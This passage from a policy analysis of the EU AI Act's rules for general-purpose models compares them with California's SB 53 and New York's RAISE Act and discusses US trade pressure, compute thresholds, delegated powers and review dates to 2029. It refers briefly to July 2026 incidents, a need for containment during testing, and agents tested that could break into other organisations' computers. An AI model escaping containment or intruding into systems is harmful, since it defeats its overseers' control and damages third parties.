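| Outside testing before release | Normally required by the code | Company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered |
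| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

France proposed raising the EU threshold to 10^26, which would have matched California's. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer can be several hundred times California's maximum for one violation.

SB 53 goes further in two respects. It requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which is the point in dispute between the Commission and the companies. It also requires them to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can compare what they promise. Public documents therefore probably make California look more influential than it is, since the EU's strongest demands concern documents that only the AI Office receives.

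California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The threat of a fine makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul said the law built on California's framework.

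It is less clear that California borrowed from the EU's code of practice when it wrote SB 53. In METR's side-by-side comparison, the two texts overlap more in substance than in wording. For example, the code requires measurable risk tiers, while SB 53 requires companies to describe their thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Both texts drew on frameworks that companies had already written, which explains most of the similarity.

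The companies' own documents combine the two laws most clearly. OpenAI's framework takes harmful manipulation from the EU code and its definition of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from SB 53. It also covers some internal use, in wording close to California's. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which any developer can adapt, is based mainly on the code. Companies seem to be writing one set of procedures to satisfy both laws, and the stricter law may end up setting the standard for each duty.

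Elsewhere, few governments have imitated the Act. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that Peru had already passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the Act is better understood as one experiment among several, from which governments can learn. That describes the relationship between the EU and California better than a one-way export of European rules does.

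### American pressure since August 2025

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". Four days later President Donald Trump threatened to impose tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or platform rules he considered discriminatory. The chip limits would have directly hurt European AI developers.

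US pressure grew in December, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act while the EU negotiated it.

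These threats were about online platforms and taxes, not Article 55. But a company fined for breaching Article 55 would probably be American too, and Washington could respond in the same way. Mistral was named in the threats, so retaliation could also hit the European developer that governments most want to protect.

American critics now have a more specific case against the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Washington think tank ITIF, Nagrath (2026) argues that compliance costs and possible fines could deter American investment and weaken the US lead over China. American companies do bear most of the burden, but mainly because they build most of the models. The argument about China is stronger where Chinese developers can ignore the rules, though that is also a reason to enforce the rules against them.

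The pressure seems to have made the Commission cautious. A New York Times report, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German EPP member and an ally of von der Leyen, complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. But enforcement could also be slow because the AI Office is small and its legal position on the July incidents is uncertain.

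The Commission has reasons to be bolder than in 2025. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU, so officials can point to actual harm when they question an American company. The United States has also restricted frontier models on security grounds, which makes it harder for American officials to call every such restriction an attack on innovation. Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax", but Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely.

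A friendlier Congress would not remove the immediate threat, because the president can impose many tariffs and visa bans without a new law. The X case is probably the best guide to what the Commission will do. The Commission fined X despite Trump's threats, but took two years and chose a modest amount for a company of that size. American pressure is therefore more likely to delay cases and reduce fines than to stop enforcement. Binding commitments to improve security would be the easiest outcome for the Commission to defend in Washington.

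## When and how the model rules could be reopened

American pressure can slow enforcement, but only the EU's institutions can change the model rules. The Commission can change the compute threshold, rewrite its guidelines and have the code revised, all without a new law or a change to Article 55. The Act also schedules reviews for 2028 and 2029, and the Commission can propose an amendment at any time.

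### Moving the threshold without a new law

Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when they no longer "reflect the state of the art", for instance because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. Article 52(4) also lets it use delegated acts to change the criteria for designating individual models, such as the number of users. Neither power covers the four duties in Article 55, the fines or the research exemption.

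According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. They then have three months to object, which either can extend to six. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

Objecting to a delegated act is hard because the EU treaties require a majority of all members in Parliament (361 votes) or a qualified majority in the Council. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left held 312 seats between them in 2024, so with those numbers they could not stop the Commission from raising the threshold without help from the EPP. The EPP and the groups to its right held 375 and could block a lower threshold. The Commission can therefore narrow the rules by delegated act more easily than it can widen them.

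The Commission has considered using this power. In February 2026 it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave new systemic-risk criteria a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an MLex report about an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still 10^25 when enforcement began in August.

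### Raise it, lower it or replace it?

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for a higher threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission does not necessarily share their conclusions. They recommend 10^26 operations because the present threshold would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

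The table shows which models would enter or leave. It includes 10^24 because The Future Society wanted stricter duties to start there in 2023.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 (now) | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | About 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
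| A hypothetical newer model | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers of older models such as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the Commission adopted a threshold of 10^26 by the start of February 2027, the change could take effect before that deadline even if Parliament or the Council used the full six months. Some of these models would then leave the category before their developers had to meet Article 55 for them.

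A higher threshold would not stay suitable for long. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the Commission would soon face the same decision again.

The case for lowering the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations in 2024 could be matched with 5 × 10^24 in 2026, and the newer model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. But a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover much weaker models from earlier years. Erben and colleagues treat lowering the threshold as a last resort and suggest that it might require a second test based on a model's development date.

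They also cite the regulator's capacity as a reason to raise the threshold. Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. That is almost two people per model if 20 models are above the threshold, but more than five models per person if 200 are. This reason is weaker than it looks because Article 55 makes developers do the testing, and the AI Office can choose which models to examine itself. If the threshold depends on staffing, which models count as dangerous will depend partly on the EU budget.

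A harder problem is that companies are finding ways to improve models with little or no extra training compute. They can train an existing model further to improve its reasoning, or let it use more compute on each answer, which doesn't count as training. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stage after the main training run, and Erben and colleagues thought this might signal a wider shift. If capability rises while training compute barely moves, no compute threshold will reliably separate the most capable models from the rest.

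One alternative is to measure capability directly. Another is to count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, examines this option. The rationale, as CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains, is that a widely used model can influence society on a large scale. Counting users suits a risk such as manipulation, but it suits biological weapons or loss of control much less well, since a model with a hundred users could still help one of them build a weapon. Companies also learn how many users a model has only after release, whereas they can estimate training compute before they start training.

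The Commission could link the threshold to the largest known training run instead of fixing a number. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run, a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would set it at 5 × 10^25. The Commission would not have to keep amending the threshold, but a company starting to train a model might not know whether it would qualify. Leading developers could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest runs.

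Erben and colleagues also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. That is hard to fit into the Act's procedure, because Parliament and the Council can take six months to consider one change, by which time the next review would be due.

On balance, the case for some increase in the threshold is good, because the category is meant for the most advanced models. But a tenfold increase should come with a working method for finding capable models below the new threshold, and the Commission gave that work lower priority in February.

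Any threshold also depends on developers reporting compute honestly. Estimates based on hardware and on model size can differ by a factor of two, so a model reported at 7 × 10^25 might come out at 1.4 × 10^26 by the other method. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for both estimates and checking them against data from cloud companies, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. This supports the case for the EU to verify compute figures itself, as The Future Society and others urged in the November 2026 letter that Uuk summarised.

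### When the Commission's power runs out

The Commission holds its powers over the threshold and the designation criteria for five years from 1 August 2024. Parliament and the Council did not restart that period in the omnibus, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

By about 1 November 2028, at least nine months before these powers expire, the Commission must report on how it has used them. Parliament or the Council can oppose renewal until about 1 May 2029. If neither does, the powers continue for another five years from August 2029. Either institution can also revoke them at any time, though changes already in force would stand.

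If the Commission's power to change the threshold lapsed, the systemic-risk rules would still apply at the existing threshold, and only a new law could raise it. The rules would then cover more models every year as training runs grew. Politicians who want lighter rules therefore have good reason to let the Commission keep this power.

### Rewriting the guidelines and the code

The Commission can change its guidelines on what counts as training compute even more easily, since neither Parliament nor the Council can block them. If it started counting the compute used to train a distilled model's parent, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations whose parent used 10^26 would go from well below the threshold to well above it. The Commission could also relax the guidelines, for example by counting less of the compute spent on synthetic data. Courts can reject its interpretation whether it tightens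 or relaxes them.

The AI Office must review the code of practice at least every two years, so the first review is due around the summer of 2027. The experts needed more than nine months to write the original, so a substantial revision would probably have to begin well before then. Containment during testing is an obvious subject after the July 2026 incidents, because the code's security measures deal mainly with theft. A new text would need a new assessment from the Commission and new signatures. Companies could refuse to sign a text they found too strict, which gives them some influence over its content.

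A European technical standard could eventually take over part of the code's role. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models. The first standard for high-risk systems took almost three and a half years from request to publication. At that pace, a standard for models requested in January 2027 would be published in mid-2030, so developers will probably rely on the code until at least then.

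### The reviews of 2028 and 2029

Article 112 sets out the Act's scheduled reviews, which the omnibus did not amend. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and whether to upgrade it. This evaluation is the best scheduled opportunity to correct weaknesses in enforcement, such as the missing reference to Article 55 in the Commission's power to request compliance.

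A second report due that day covers standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy, and whether binding measures are needed. A third deals with the Act's governance and supervision more broadly. It must examine in particular the resources of national authorities and the fines they impose, neither of which much affects the companies covered by Article 55.

The Commission must report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and, if appropriate, propose amendments. Article 112 does not specifically require a review of the 10^25 threshold or the four duties, but the general report can cover both.

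That report must also consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reported in September that the idea already has support. An agency could be further from trade politics than the Commission, and it might address Austria's complaint that the AI Office is not independent. But creating one would require a new law changing who enforces the model rules, and opponents could use the same bill to change the rules themselves. The Commission must reconsider the question in another report by August 2031.

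### A new proposal before the reviews

The Commission's digital fitness check, a review of how EU digital laws work together, could lead to a proposal before any of these dates. The public consultation closed on 11 March 2026, before the Commission could fine model developers and before the July incidents. A fitness check normally ends with a report by Commission staff, and any change to the Act would then need a separate proposal.

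*EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that simplification and competitiveness remain high on the agenda in the Commission's work programme for 2027. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation", according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Neither statement settles what will happen to Article 55. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry considers the simplification programme too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

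France and CCIA Europe want a higher threshold, which the Commission could set without a new law. Mario Draghi wants officials to act on risks that models have already demonstrated, and that would require rewriting Article 55. Safety groups want stricter enforcement, most of which is possible under the present text.

Models that companies use only internally are the hardest case. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may already cover models that a company never releases to the public. If the Court of Justice disagreed, only an amendment could bring them under the Act, because the Commission can't narrow the research exemption by delegated act.

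The most likely reason for an early reopening is another delay to the rules for high-risk systems, which are due on 2 December 2027. Only one of the standards for those systems was finished by October 2026, and if the others are late again, companies will ask for more time. The omnibus took about eight months, so at the same speed the Commission would have to propose a delay by about April 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have another chance to add changes to Article 55, even if the Commission had proposed none.

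### How the dates fit the elections

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| April 2027 | French presidential election |
| About summer 2027 | First review of the code of practice |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses apply |
| 2 August 2028 | Reports on the AI Office, governance and energy standards |
| About 1 November 2028 | Commission's report on its delegated powers |
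| About 1 May 2029 | Last chance to oppose renewing those powers |
| June 2029 | European elections |
| 2 August 2029 | Report on the whole Act |

The French election could affect a second delay to the high-risk rules, because a proposal for one would have to appear at about the same time. France's present government has asked for a higher threshold, and a far-right president would be unlikely to want stricter rules for French developers. But France has one vote in the Council and about 15% of the EU's population. It would need allies, above all Germany, which in 2026 asked for clearer definitions rather than lighter duties.

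The 2029 elections limit what the scheduled reviews can achieve. Parliament's last session before the 2024 elections was in late April. If the 2029 calendar is similar, and Parliament again needs the almost seven months it took to approve the omnibus, it would have to receive a proposal by about late September 2028. The reports on the AI Office and governance are due less than two months before that deadline. Unless the Commission publishes them early or has a bill ready at the same time, the next Parliament will probably have to decide on any resulting amendment.

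The report on the whole Act comes even later, about two months after the elections. The outgoing Commission would write it, but a new Commission would decide what to do with it. If the groups to the right of the EPP gain seats, the EPP will depend less on the centre and left, which have been more willing to defend the Act. Supporters of Article 55 may therefore prefer an early review to one in 2029, if they can keep it narrow.

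### Is it wrong to reopen the law so soon?

EDRi objects to reopening laws before they apply, and warns that the EU's digital laws could remain open to pressure whenever they become inconvenient. It also points out that legislators added new bans through the omnibus even though the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing banned practices.

This is a strong objection to the delay of the high-risk rules, because companies that had prepared for them gained nothing from doing so. It is less directly relevant to Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. But the Commission has only just begun to enforce that article and has not yet announced a formal investigation. Weakening it now would change it before anyone knew how well it worked.

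The opposing argument is that AI changes too quickly for a law written in 2023. Erben and colleagues admit that their own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. That is a good reason to update thresholds and test methods often, but a poor one to rewrite the four duties. Legislators anticipated the updates by leaving those details to delegated acts and the code. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks does not depend on how many operations a training run takes.

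The speed of change is a better argument for amending the research exemption. Legislators wrote the exemption before companies were testing agents that could break into other organisations' computers, and only legislators can change it. But safety advocates who asked for that amendment would be inviting Parliament and the Council to reconsider the rest of the chapter too. According to Uuk's summary of their November letter, The Future Society and its co-signatories asked for full enforcement of the existing rules, rather than amendments to the Act, and for an international body on AI stability that Canada has proposed.
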